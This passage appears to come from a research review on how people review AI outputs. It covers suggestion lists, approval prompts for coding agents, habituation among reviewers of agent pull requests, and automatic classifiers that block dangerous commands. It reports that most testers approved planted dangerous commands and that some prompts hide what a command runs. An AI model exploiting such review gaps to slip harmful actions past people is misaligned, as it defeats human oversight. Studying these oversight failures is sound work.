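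Dang and colleagues also found that when people saw one suggestion at a time, letting them type an instruction to the AI raised acceptance from 45 to 65 percent. Better-aimed suggestions therefore produced much of the increase that extra suggestions did, although some people found that writing instructions interrupted them.

Higher acceptance doesn't necessarily save time. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) found no statistically significant time savings for people who could choose among suggested sentences when writing replies, compared with people who wrote unaided. The researchers think the time spent choosing and the time wasted on poor suggestions may have canceled out the time saved on typing.

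Programmers have mixed views of longer lists of suggestions. *Grounded Copilot* (2022) observed people using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that can show several suggestions in a separate pane. Five participants disliked the pane because it added to their mental load, and some gave too much weight to the first suggestion they read. Others combined code from several suggestions, or took a recurring pattern as a sign that Copilot was confident. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), participants valued having suggestions to compare but struggled to tell the nearly identical code apart by reading it. Neither study varied the number of suggestions, so similar code and an awkward layout may have caused the complaints as much as the length of the list did.

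### When there is only one proposal

An approve-or-reject decision carries at most one bit of information, and it may not feel like a decision. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that some writers treated an AI suggestion that appeared in their text as the default and didn't see themselves as choosing whether to include it.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people who use Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, approve 97 percent of its requests to run a command and reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. Because approval of commands is more predictable, the average decision about a command carries 0.19 bits of information, compared with 0.96 bits for a plan.

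Hyman found that people respond faster to signals they expect. If that carries over to reviewing AI work, users should approve commands very quickly. Responding quickly to a frequently lit lamp in Hyman's experiment did no harm, but a reviewer who approves commands quickly may miss the rare dangerous one they are there to catch.

If 97 percent of the commands were safe and useful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of them, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure review quality, an experimenter has to include proposals known to be bad. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or rejected commands while working on coding tasks. At one point in each session, the permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session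 and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, although every prompt offered two options.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most of these prompts with automatic checks. Even so, the setting alone is unlikely to explain a miss rate of 86 percent on clearly dangerous commands.

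Reviewers of real code also seem to become more lenient. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from AI agents. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenths of people's reviews.

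Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew, but they didn't measure the code's quality directly. If the agents improved, reviewers should have approved more of their work and found less to comment on. The same projects approved a falling share of changes written by people, so reviewers probably didn't become more lenient in general, but better AI code would also fit this pattern.

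Review time doesn't settle the question either. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but Yu and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to waiting. Even time spent reading can be uninformative. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered an AI system's clarifying questions spent no longer on responses that broke one of their requirements than on responses that met them all.

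In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Developers would therefore be wrong to treat every approval as evidence that the user liked the action.

Even a careful reviewer may lack the information needed to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a user may have to approve the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but executes whatever code is in that file. Reading the prompt takes a second, but checking the command properly would mean reading the whole file. Incident reports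 can't show how often such approvals cause harm, because they leave out approvals that caused none.

### Changing what people have to read

If reading is the main burden, tools that direct people to the important parts could help more than shorter lists. Highlighting is the simplest of these, but the evidence for it is weak. The matching colors in Swoopes and colleagues' experiment didn't significantly reduce reported workload. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators used an interface in which clicking on a word highlighted it in the article and in all five summaries. All six called the highlighting useful, although one never used it. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46 and the work took longer, but highlighting may not be the cause, because the annotators also had the harder task of ranking their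 top choices instead of picking one.

Nearly two-thirds of the words they highlighted were nouns. Checking the nouns is a quick way to see whether a summary mentions a person or place, but not whether it is wrong about what the person did. A reader who looks only at the highlighted words could miss the error that should decide the choice.

Grouping similar outputs also reduces how much people have to review, as it did with clips of robots. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of text outputs that merges shared wording and branches where the outputs differ. They compared it with a plain list in three experiments with 40 to 47 people each. The graph helped people judge more accurately which of two sets of outputs was more diverse, but they were more accurate with the list when finding specific differences between two sets or understanding the content of one.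 Reif and colleagues therefore recommend using both, the graph for an overview and the full texts for details.

Merging can also make a shared mistake look trustworthy. *LLMartini* (2025) presents a tool that combines answers from several AI models. It colors passages that only one model wrote and leaves passages that several models agree on uncolored, to signal consensus and reliability. If most of the models made the same mistake about Keira, the mistake would appear as plain text and the correct answer would stand out as the exception.

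A model can also screen outputs before anyone reads them. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) found that a model could hide a quarter of Copilot's code suggestions, and that programmers would have rejected 95 percent of the hidden ones. They would have accepted the other 5 percent, about one in 80 of all suggestions. That loss is small if programmers judge suggestions correctly, but the method learns from their choices and would also learn their mistakes.

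In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) screened code by asking users what the code should do. Fifteen programmers looked for a correct program among five suggestions, of which at most one was right. In one version of the task, they saw all five at once. In another, the system first showed them two tests, such as a sample input with a proposed output, and asked whether a correct program should pass each one. It then removed the programs that contradicted their answers. With the tests, the share of correct decisions rose from 40 to 84 percent, reported mental load fell from 45 to 28 on a 100-point scale, and the time taken didn't change significantly.

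The shorter list can't explain most of this improvement, because three or four suggestions usually remained. A random guess would be right 20 percent of the time with five suggestions and at most 33 percent with three. The tests probably helped more by making programmers think about what the code should do and by giving them something to check the suggestions against.

One wrong answer can remove every correct program. In a third version, programmers had to supply the output themselves. In one test, the correct output was the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. The answer is 0, but half of the programmers who got this test said 3, so the system discarded the only correct program before they could see it. Everyone who was shown the answer 0 and only had to confirm it did so correctly. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a test when they are unsure.

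Anthropic's automatic check, a model that reviews each command and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6 percent. These figures don't measure how often the check blocks harmless commands. Users are never asked about the dangerous commands it lets through, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.
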